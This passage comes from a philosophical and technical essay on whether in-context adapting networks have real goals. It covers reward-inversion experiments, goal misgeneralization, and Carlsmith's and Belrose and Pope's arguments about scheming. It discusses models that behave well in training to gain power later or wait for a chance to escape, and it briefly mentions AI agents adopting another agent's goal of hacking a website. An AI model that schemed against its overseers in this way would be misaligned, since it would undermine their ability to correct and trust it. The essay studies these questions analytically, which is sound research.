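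ORBIT had already trained on Wordle, which also involves guessing a hidden sequence and using feedback on which symbols are right and where they belong, so it did not learn Mastermind from scratch. It also left much of the available information in Mastermind unused. There are only $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ possible codes, and feedback from six earlier guesses is more than enough for a careful player to identify the code by the third attempt.

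The prompts also explained the aim of each game and told the model to use information from earlier episodes. Lin and colleagues show that a learned way of using experience can transfer to a new game, but the model did not have to discover from reward what counted as winning. One could describe the model as pursuing the goal in the prompt or as following a broad rule for carrying out instructions, and the success rates fit both descriptions equally well.

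A similar problem arises in robotics when the agent can see its goal. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 50% on held-out families of robot-arm tasks, where MetaBFM's success rate was close to zero. But the METTA agent could see the goal's coordinates in these tests, whereas Grigsby and colleagues hid them.

METTA's memory is a small model whose weights change while the agent acts, so it is a borderline case of in-context adaptation, although the rule for changing them is fixed. When Najar and colleagues switched off the weight changes, the agent performed about as well on the tasks with ten training families and visible goals. Its performance fell sharply in a maze with a hidden goal and rare rewards. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without weight changes was still behind after 25 episodes. The success on new families therefore does not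 show that the agent had learned from reward what to do there.

A cleaner example comes from a 2023 study by Kirsch and colleagues, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. Moeini and colleagues report that an agent trained to control a simulated four-legged "ant" could then solve Cartpole, where it had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Kirsch and colleagues created extra training tasks by randomly transforming the agent's observations and actions, so no fixed response to a particular input could work across all of them. Moving from ant to cart changed the dynamics and the type of task, but higher reward still meant success. Moeini and colleagues consider it an open problem why recent agents generalise better than early ones.

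### Numerical rewards in a prompt

In most of these experiments, a high reward always meant success. This link is easy to change with a language model, because an experimenter can write a different number in the prompt.

Monea and colleagues replaced the category names in their classification tasks with abstract labels to make the tasks harder to solve from prior knowledge. In one task, a Llama model sorted customers' banking questions into 77 categories. With the simplest method, which kept all the model's past answers and rewards in the prompt, accuracy went from 2.0% to 1.8%. When the prompt kept only answers that had earned a reward, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 45.4%.

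The reward helped in the second method, but much of its effect came from the program that assembled the prompt. That program removed the wrong answers, so the model could improve by imitating the right ones, even if it would not have chosen them for their rewards. The failure of the first method suggests that this model could not select the right answers itself.

Song and colleagues argue for the stronger conclusion that the forward pass of an adapting network implements a reinforcement learning algorithm. They cite the success of Laskin and colleagues' network on bandits with reversed arms, but that reversal only changed which arms were rewarded and left the meaning of a reward the same. They also report that their language models did worse when the prompt contained no rewards, which is more direct evidence that the rewards mattered.

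Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, challenge this with wrong rewards. (Their paper has also appeared under the title *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*.) Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, attempted programming problems and simulated science tasks while its earlier attempts accumulated in the prompt. For programs, the reward was the fraction of tests passed. The researchers compared true rewards with random ones, with no rewards at all, and with flipped ones,

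$$r_{\text{flipped}} = r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r_{\text{true}}.$$

If rewards range from 0 to 1, a program that passes 90% of its tests gets a reward of 0.9 in the true condition and 0.1 in the flipped one.

Attempts with true rewards did better than attempts with no history in the prompt, but random or missing rewards produced almost the same improvement. With flipped rewards, the model did slightly worse on programming, but still much better than without a history. Instructions to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards made little difference.

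In another test, Kwon and colleagues gave six language models the same five past attempts and changed only the rewards. They classified a problem as reward-sensitive if a model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, flipped rewards, or no past attempts. Only 14 of 360 combinations of problem and model met this standard. In another 133, the model improved without meeting it, and in the remaining 213 it did not improve.

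The count of 14 may exaggerate how little the rewards matter, because ties counted against reward sensitivity. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, the true-reward condition would still score best of the three in at least a third of the 147 cases that improved. It did so in fewer than a tenth, which suggests ties were common, perhaps because several conditions reached full marks. The similar improvement under all four conditions is better evidence that the rewards matter little.

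The researchers also measured how each past program affected what Qwen-3.5-9B would write next. Including the worst program in the prompt without any rewards raised the average log probability of its tokens (small units of text) by 0.416. With true rewards, the increase was 0.360. The low reward discouraged the model from repeating the program, but this effect, a difference of 0.056, was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program. Rewards also shifted what the model wrote slightly in the expected direction. It reproduced the worst program in 2.5% of samples with true rewards and 3.1% without rewards, and the best program in 3.0% with true rewards and 1.8% without.

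Kwon and colleagues disagree with Song and colleagues about what happens without rewards, but their methods differ enough that both results could be correct. Song and colleagues put as many past attempts in the prompt as would fit, and in some rounds told the model to build on the attempts with the highest rewards, which is hard to do when there are no rewards. Kwon and colleagues limited the prompt to ten past attempts and used other models and mostly different tasks.

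The flipped rewards count against the idea that Qwen-3.5-9B was trying to get a high reward. If it had been, and could tell which programs earned high rewards, it should have written worse programs. But it may still have been trying to write correct programs, since the prompt described the problem and the model already knew a good deal about programming. A person who is sure that an answer is right may ignore a low mark. The experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores the reward from one that has better evidence of what counts as success.

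### Following a misleading partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that has better evidence available but does not act on it. The agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, which it does not know at the start. During training, it learned to follow a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as it accumulated negative reward.

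The agent still moved skilfully and kept track of its partner, so it did not fail for lack of those abilities. Its failure counts against reward as its aim only if it received reward as an input. Without that input, it could not have noticed its losses in this way, and we could learn nothing from its behaviour about how it responds to reward. According to DeepMind's summary of the research, the agent could observe its negative reward but did not use this information to change course.

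An agent that wanted to visit the spheres in the right order, and believed its partner knew that order, would also start by following the partner. But repeated losses should make it doubt the partner. This agent kept following, which fits "follow the partner" better than "get reward". Its training explains why, because the partner had always been reliable and the agent had never needed to treat losses as a reason to leave. Like the walker trained with only one reward function, it had a signal that it had not learned to use in this way. Training with some unreliable partners might have produced a different agent, so the case doesn't show that adapting agents in general fail to pursue reward.

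### Changing what the signal means

The most informative missing experiment would change what the reward signal means while keeping the task the same, and repeat this on networks with increasingly varied training. Sasnauskas and colleagues came close by poisoning rewards, but they corrupted the signal on some pulls instead of giving it a new, consistent meaning.

Suppose every task offers a good option that truly pays 1 and a bad option that truly pays −1. The meta-objective uses the true payment $R$, while the network receives the signal

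$$s = mR,$$

where $m$ is either 1 or −1 and stays the same throughout a context. If the network met only unfamiliar options, it could not tell which meaning applied. Each context should therefore begin with an option that always truly pays 1, so that the first signal reveals $m$.

Researchers would train separate networks on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 types of task. In half of the types, $m$ would vary between contexts, and in the other half it would always be 1. They would then test each network on types from the second half with $m=-1$. Training would have included the options, the required actions and the inverted signal, but not in this combination.

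The network's share of good choices after trying both options would distinguish three results. A share near 1 would mean that the network had used the first signal to interpret the later ones, even in types of task where it had never needed to. A share near one half would suggest confusion and reveal little about the network's aim. A share near 0 would mean that the network consistently chose the option with the high signal, although the first signal had shown that high was bad. Lack of skill could not easily explain a share near 0, because a network that couldn't do the task would score near one half. The bandit agent trained on an inverted signal also did consistently worse than chance once the ordinary signal returned.

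A second series of networks should train with $m$ always equal to 1. Greater variety might make these networks seek high signals more consistently, because a high signal would be one of the few things common to success in every task. They could do very well on the usual tests of generalisation and still choose the bad option whenever the signal was inverted. The first series would show whether varying the signal's meaning in some tasks leads a network to treat it as evidence of reward in others. This change might happen abruptly at some number of task types, as it did for Raventós and colleagues' transformers, or it might never happen.

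The test would be easier to run on a language model. Kwon and colleagues flipped the rewards without telling the model, in tasks where it already had some information about what made a good answer. Researchers could instead use abstract labels, so that the numerical reward was the only evidence of success, and state in half of the prompts that lower numbers were better. If the model used the numbers as evidence, it would choose labels with low numbers when told that lower was better, and labels with high numbers otherwise. If it ignored the numbers, it would do equally badly in both conditions.

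## What the case shows about goal realism and goal reductionism

If researchers ran the test with the inverted signal and a network kept choosing whichever option produced the high number, a goal realist could say that an internal aim at high numbers produced these choices. A goal reductionist could say that the network had learned a general tendency to choose high numbers, and that "aim" is a convenient word for it. The result would not decide between them, but adapting networks create difficulties for both. The target changes while the skill stays the same, as realists would expect of a goal. But training supplied a rule for responding to inputs, which is closer to what reductionists describe.

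### The goal slot and the explicit objective

The clearest realist picture is still the one with a goal slot and a separate engine. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) describes the engine as a model of the world, an ability to work out which steps lead to which results, and other skills, none of which has to change when the goal does. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, has an example that fits this picture, in which the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal.

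Carlsmith raises the picture when he asks whether training could turn an ordinary model into a schemer, but he does not endorse it. Training adjusts the weights in tiny steps, and it can find only changes that improve performance at each step. Changing the contents of a slot might be such a change. But he doubts that people have such a slot. If a man mostly wants to spend the near future with his family, a tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain seems unlikely to make him care most about the distant future.

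In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that runs a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. An observer could still infer a "behavioural objective" for the cap, if only the trivial one of acting exactly as it does. A mesa-objective, by contrast, is one that a trained optimizer uses to choose between options. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to produce coherent objectives, but say they do not know whether it is necessary or sufficient for them.

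A system can have an explicit objective without having a goal slot. A chess program may score positions with an explicit formula and also use shortcuts that suit only a player trying to win, such as rules about which moves to ignore. If a programmer reverses the formula so that the program tries to lose, it may ignore the moves it now needs.

### Where the slot would be

In Dark Room, the network's way of moving stays the same from room to room while its destination changes, so it seems to have a goal slot. That slot may be the reward signal, together with the record it leaves in the network's activations. An experimenter could in principle overwrite that record and leave the network's skills unchanged. The two look fairly separate in Fang and Rajan's grid network, whose map hardly depended on rewards.

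But the contents of this slot come from the room and last only as long as the context. Realists want a goal to explain what a trained system will do in situations its training did not cover. At the start of a new room the slot is empty, so it cannot yet explain what the system will do there.

A goal can come from outside and still be real. A taxi driver gets a new destination from each passenger, and that destination explains the route. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face from another AI agent in July 2026. But the rewarded corner doesn't explain why the network returns to rewards, just as the destination doesn't explain why the driver takes passengers.

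The other candidate is the learned update rule, which stays constant and explains why the network returns to rewards. However, this rule contains the skill as well as the aim. The bandit counter shows how completely the two can merge. A programmer can reverse the agent's aim with one change, by making it pull arm 2 whenever it would have pulled arm 1. In both training tasks, the agent then settles on the worse arm, as if it had a separately stored goal that someone had replaced.

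The programmer can get the same behaviour, apart from ties, by leaving the choice rule alone and swapping the additions and subtractions, which looks like a change in what the agent believes about wins and losses. Nothing in the counter determines whether its plus and minus signs belong to the goal or to the beliefs. The counter also has no place for a different kind of goal, such as collecting exactly ten payments and then avoiding more, because it does not record how many payments it has received.

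The realist therefore faces a dilemma, because the part that an experimenter can separate from the network's skills is temporary and comes from the room, while the constant part that comes from training may be inseparable from those skills.

Larger networks may differ from the counter. Grigsby and colleagues' MetaBFM has a real slot for a goal, the weights $z$, which specify the reward to maximise. But the researchers designed that slot and wrote the procedure that fills it.

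### When a separate goal is worth its cost

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that training will not normally produce a goal slot, because slots are inefficient. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that fully separating the goal from the rest of a system forces the system to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another, and to give up shortcuts that work only for the present goal. A network that trains on one task gains nothing from this separation.

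Meta-training changes this calculation because a network whose goal may be on any of 81 squares needs routes to all of them. Representing the destination and combining it with general knowledge of the room can be simpler than learning 81 separate routines. Millidge's argument then implies that training should separate whatever varies across tasks and merge whatever stays the same.

Grigsby and colleagues' two-legged walker fits this prediction. Its training varied only its body, and afterwards it could adapt to a new body but not to a reward for walking backwards. In ordinary meta-training, success means high reward in every task, so the aim of getting reward doesn't vary between tasks. That aim is therefore among the things we should least expect to find in a slot, even in a network with a clean slot for destinations.

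### A constant aim or a messy one

A realist can accept that the network's targets are temporary and say that its real goal is the higher-order aim, which is the same in every room. The realist can then still claim that an internal factor explains behaviour, but has to give up the idea of a goal slot. It also remains unclear exactly what the goal is, because several descriptions of the higher-order aim fit the same behaviour.

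Belrose and Pope discuss a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aimed at black dots would eat just as well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one the frog aims at. He also thought natural selection could not have selected for one over the other, and he saw this as a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the assumption that the frog has an inner goal with precise content.

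A realist need not go as far as Fodor. The rival descriptions of the Dark Room network predict different behaviour when the signal's meaning changes, so an experiment could rule some of them out. The network's goal could then be real but no more precise than its behaviour across all such experiments. But a realist who accepts this can no longer treat the goal as something fully definite that exists before any behaviour.

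The other reply does not require clean structure. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report, Carlsmith calls a system cleanly goal-directed if we can divide its cognition into a goal and an engine for achieving it. In a messy system, the apparent goal comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate. He treats the difference as a matter of degree and places people somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, but they can also reach into a cookie jar without deciding to.

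Carlsmith also suggests that varied environments favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, while a need for speed in a narrow range of environments favours local heuristics. For example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would misfire in cryptocurrency trading. The bandit counter is an extreme case of such specialisation.

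The messy view fits the evidence about adapting networks better than the goal-slot view does, but it weakens the predictions that made realism useful. If goals and abilities mix, changing the goal may also damage the abilities. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate, and Fred loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, even if they are equally intelligent and fit, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. A schemer might similarly do worse in training than a model with no ulterior motive.

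The messy view also brings realists closer to reductionists. Both can agree that a network's heuristics cause its behaviour, but they still disagree about whether the heuristics work together closely enough to count as one goal.

### Reading goals off the training data

Belrose and Pope hold that an AI system tends to behave in ways similar to the behaviour it was trained on, so if that behaviour is directed at a goal, we can usefully describe the system as pursuing a similar one. They extend this to reinforcement learning, which they regard as a generalised form of imitation in which the system learns to repeat its attempts that went better than expected and avoid the others.

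They argue that we could not determine a system's goal even from an explicit inner objective. In their example, a hospital uses a planning system that asks a language model for $N$ possible operation plans. A second network estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches and has an explicit objective, but what it does depends on the plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the estimates.

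A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and that this plan gets the lowest score. The chance that at least one of $N$ proposals is of this kind is

$$1 - 0.999^N,$$

which is about 1% for $N=10$ and 63% for $N=1{,}000$. With the same objective, the hospital nearly always operates in one case and usually doesn't in the other. Belrose and Pope expect more search to produce absurd plans of this sort. They do not expect plans to hack the server or blackmail the management, because the scoring network learned what distinguishes risky plans from safe ones in past records, and such schemes are not extreme examples of that.

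The example shows that a system's objective may differ greatly from the label we give it. It is weaker evidence that inner objectives are irrelevant, because the cleaning plan does get the lowest score, and anyone who knew that the system was minimising a score and how the score worked could have predicted the result.

Inferring an adapting network's goals from its training data works well in some cases. Someone who watched the bandit agent avoid 1s during training with an inverted signal could predict that it would fail once the ordinary signal returned, while someone who thought its goal was to collect payments would probably get this wrong.

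The method is harder to apply when the agent does well with reward functions that its training data never contained. Lee and colleagues' transformer, for instance, reached goals on squares that had never held the goal during training. A list of behaviours from the data, such as going to the left corner in one situation and the right corner in another, would not include going to the new square. The network learned a relation between where reward appears and what to do later, and the new square is a new case of that relation.

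The reductionist can fairly reply that this relation was in the data too. In Laskin and colleagues' records, an algorithm returns to rewards in many different tasks, so a network that imitates it can learn the general pattern as well as the specific locations. On this account, "go back to where the reward was" is just a broad heuristic.

The reply works, but predicting an AI system's goals is then not as easy as Belrose and Pope suggest, because the same records fit many relations. The agent that kept following a misleading partner, for example, had learned a relation that fitted its training as well as "get reward" did. Belrose and Pope do say that training data can contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody yet knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. People most want to know a system's goals in those situations.

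### How a broad heuristic differs from a goal

If "return to where the reward was" is a heuristic, what else would it need to be a goal? *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes two properties. A goal controls rational behaviour, meaning it can override impulses and habits. It is also compositional, meaning it combines with other representations, including knowledge of the world, in ways that systematically affect behaviour.

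Only some adapting networks have the second property. A rule that repeats the moves that preceded a reward does not combine with other information, and it fails if the network starts somewhere else. Fang and Rajan's grid network combines the reward's location with a map, so by this standard its representation of that location is much more like a goal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* adds that directly combining two rational behaviours may not produce a rational one. Suppose a version of Dark Room has rewards in both top corners, each available once. The shortest route from the centre to either corner takes eight moves. A network that had learned only routines starting from the centre would walk to one corner, return to the centre, and walk to the other, which takes 24 moves. Walking to one corner and then along the top wall to the other takes 16. To find this shorter route, the network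 has to combine the destinations rather than the routines.

A reductionist could describe the better network as following another heuristic, "go to any rewarded square you haven't yet visited, from wherever you are". We could broaden this heuristic further to cover three rewards, blocked paths or rewards of different sizes. It never clearly stops being a heuristic and becomes a goal, but as it covers more combinations, it becomes harder to say what a goal would add.

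Part of the disagreement remains even if two systems behave identically. Belrose and Pope hold that a goal cannot change without changing behaviour in some possible scenario, since a difference that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. On this view, the bandit agent that calculates expected rewards has the same goal as the one that only counts, because both pull the same arm after every history. Hubinger and colleagues would distinguish them if one searched through options using an explicit objective and the other did not.

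The difference between the two agents could still matter in practice, because further training changes weights and might affect a network that calculates expected rewards in one way and a network that counts in another. Belrose and Pope could treat what happens after further training as another possible scenario. But if the scenarios include changes to a system's internal parts, most realists could accept the claim too, because differences in internal structure would then usually affect behaviour in at least one of them.

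### Dennett's real patterns

Belrose and Pope list Daniel Dennett, Rosenberg, and Paul and Patricia Churchland among the philosophers who hold some form of goal reductionism. Dennett rejects the idea that beliefs and desires must be separate items inside the head. But in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he called his position "mild realism" and contrasted it with Paul Churchland's view, which denies that beliefs exist. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all of it. The description may have exceptions, and the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it.

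We can apply this standard to Dark Room. At each of its 20 steps in an episode the network has five options, so a full list of its actions over ten episodes takes $200 \log_2 5 \approx 464$ bits. Suppose it has already found the reward in a corner, and in each episode it walks there by one of the 70 shortest routes and stays. We can then state the corner once and the route for each episode, which takes

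$$\log_2 81 + 10 \log_2 70 \approx 68 \text{ bits},$$

plus the cost of stating the rule itself, which we pay only once however many episodes and rooms we describe. The network's pursuit of the corner is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense. If it occasionally strayed, we would have to list the exceptions, but the description would still be much shorter.

Dennett's view differs from the reductionism of Belrose and Pope, who write that a system has no true underlying goal and that people may or may not decide to interpret it as having one. It differs still more from the position of Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett can agree that we choose the description and still hold that some descriptions fail. For example, an observer who thought the network was heading for the opposite corner would save no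 work in predicting its moves and would get nearly all of them wrong.

Dennett's standard does not give the realist a goal that exists before behaviour. "It is trying to reach the corner" and "it returns to where the reward was" both shorten the description of the behaviour, and Dennett does not require a hidden fact that makes only one of them correct. His standard may be enough for everyday purposes. As *Math for AI safety* observes, when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But a counting argument needs a set of separate goals to count, and patterns in behaviour do not supply one.

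### Counting goals

In his strict counting argument, Carlsmith argues that we should expect a schemer because more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer would score well in training. Belrose and Pope object that this depends on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They consider a restricted version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies the principle only to whatever explains everything else. They attack goal realism because, if goals explain behaviour, this version would let us spread our probability evenly over goals, though not over behaviours.

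Carlsmith calls this form of the argument "strict" and does not rely on it either. He supposes, for illustration, that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training could rule out half the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run has far more steps than that. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless we find a strong reason against it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if standard training on varied, long tasks produced a model that was goal-directed, understood its own situation and was somewhat better than humans. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and think the hazy version has the same flaw as the strict one.

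In a published reply to their essay, Carlsmith defended the hazy version of the counting argument with an analogy. If all we know is that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we should give substantial weight to his having gone to a Chinese one. Learning that he also went golfing, in a city with a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, would show that counting can mislead, but it would tell us little about what he likes to eat. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise doesn't by itself show that training disfavours schemers. A schemer has the same goal in training and afterwards, so it is unclear in what sense it would fail to generalise.

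Carlsmith also defended explicit goals. In his example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the ticket will help. He suggested that reductionism risks leaving out this kind of explanation. But he agreed that the nature of goal-directedness matters, and that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense. One of the essay's authors replied that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The attack on realism was a second argument, for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

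We can count an adapting network's possible goals, but treating them as equally likely gives the wrong prediction. Dark Room has 81 possible destinations, only one of which earns reward in a given room. The network settles on that square nearly every time, because the reward in the room determines its destination. If we knew nothing else and treated all 81 as equally likely, we would expect it to do so only about 1.2% of the time.

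Carlsmith argues that a schemer with almost any long-term goal would behave well in training, so reward cannot select between such goals in this way. His argument needs goals that can vary without changing behaviour in training. The network's destinations don't fit, because each one leads to different moves and different rewards. Its possible higher-order aims come closer, since "make this input high" and "stand on the square the designers chose" lead to the same moves in every training room.

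The number of such aims depends on how we divide them up. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer depends on how we pick the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Likewise, we can't infer what training will produce from a count of goals unless we know something about how training selects them.

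A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay defends counting arguments by linking them to simplicity. The commenter argues that a specification consisting of "the goal is" followed by a blank is shorter than one that adds "helpfulness", and that whatever bits happen to be in the blank become the goal. An adapting network seems to have such a blank, which its context fills with a destination. But meta-training selects strongly for filling it with the destination that the reward indicates. A network that left the choice to chance could avoid losing reward only if it already reasoned that performing well in training serves whatever goal it happens to have. In-context adaptation does not require this reasoning, and the Dark Room results show no sign of it.

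### Aims that reach beyond the training episode

A schemer also needs an aim that extends beyond the incentivised episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. He distinguishes this from the intuitive episode, which is whatever unit of time the designers find natural, such as one game of chess.

The intuitive and incentivised episodes often differ for adapting agents. For Duan and colleagues' network, the incentivised episode was its whole time in one maze, which covered several intuitive episodes. When such an agent gives up reward in the first run to do better in the second, it is doing what it was trained to do, although it may seem to care about what happens after its episode.

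In an example from Carlsmith, an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training scores each day separately, taking the 1 is better, and Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that simple agents trained by a standard policy gradient method do take it. If meta-training instead scores the total over two days, giving on the first day and taking on the second earns 11, while taking on both days earns 2. The network should then learn to give on the first day, without needing any aim beyond its training score.

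Laskin and colleagues' network is a harder case. It learned to predict actions in fixed records, so its own actions never affected its training. Training never directly penalised it for failing to earn reward, yet it explores early in a room and earns more later. It learned this pattern from the algorithm in the records, which had learned by earning reward. A training method can therefore produce concern for results that it never directly scored, or at least behaviour that looks like such concern. But nothing in the network's behaviour suggests that any such concern extends beyond its time in the room.

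A network would have to give up reward on the present task for something later to show that it had an aim extending beyond that task. Dark Room cannot test this, because nothing the network does there affects what happens later. Carlsmith thinks longer-term aims might still arise without direct pressure. For example, a model that learns to solve maths problems within five minutes may have the goal that someone solves the problem, with no time limit. But before a model understands that it is in training, designers can offer it trades between reward now and results later, and train against any preference for the later results.

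Scheming also requires behaviour that depends on circumstances, and in-context adaptation does supply that. A schemer behaves well only while this serves its aims, so, as Carlsmith points out, its good behaviour cannot be fully hard-coded. A network with frozen weights can act one way for a long time and then change after a single observation. This weakens another argument from Belrose and Pope, that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. In Dark Room, a single reward of 1 instead of 0 can determine where the network goes for many episodes. However, the network's training favoured that sensitivity, and ordinary training would not favour sensitivity to a chance of escape.

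A schemer must also work out that behaving well now will bring it power later. Carlsmith notes that this may require more goal-directedness than the training task does. His example is AlphaStar, which was trained to play the video game StarCraft. It adapts flexibly in ways that win games but is brittle in others. To play well as part of a plan to gain power after training, AlphaStar would have to be much more goal-directed and understand its own situation. The Dark Room network would have to change even more, since it can earn nearly the highest possible score by returning to one square.
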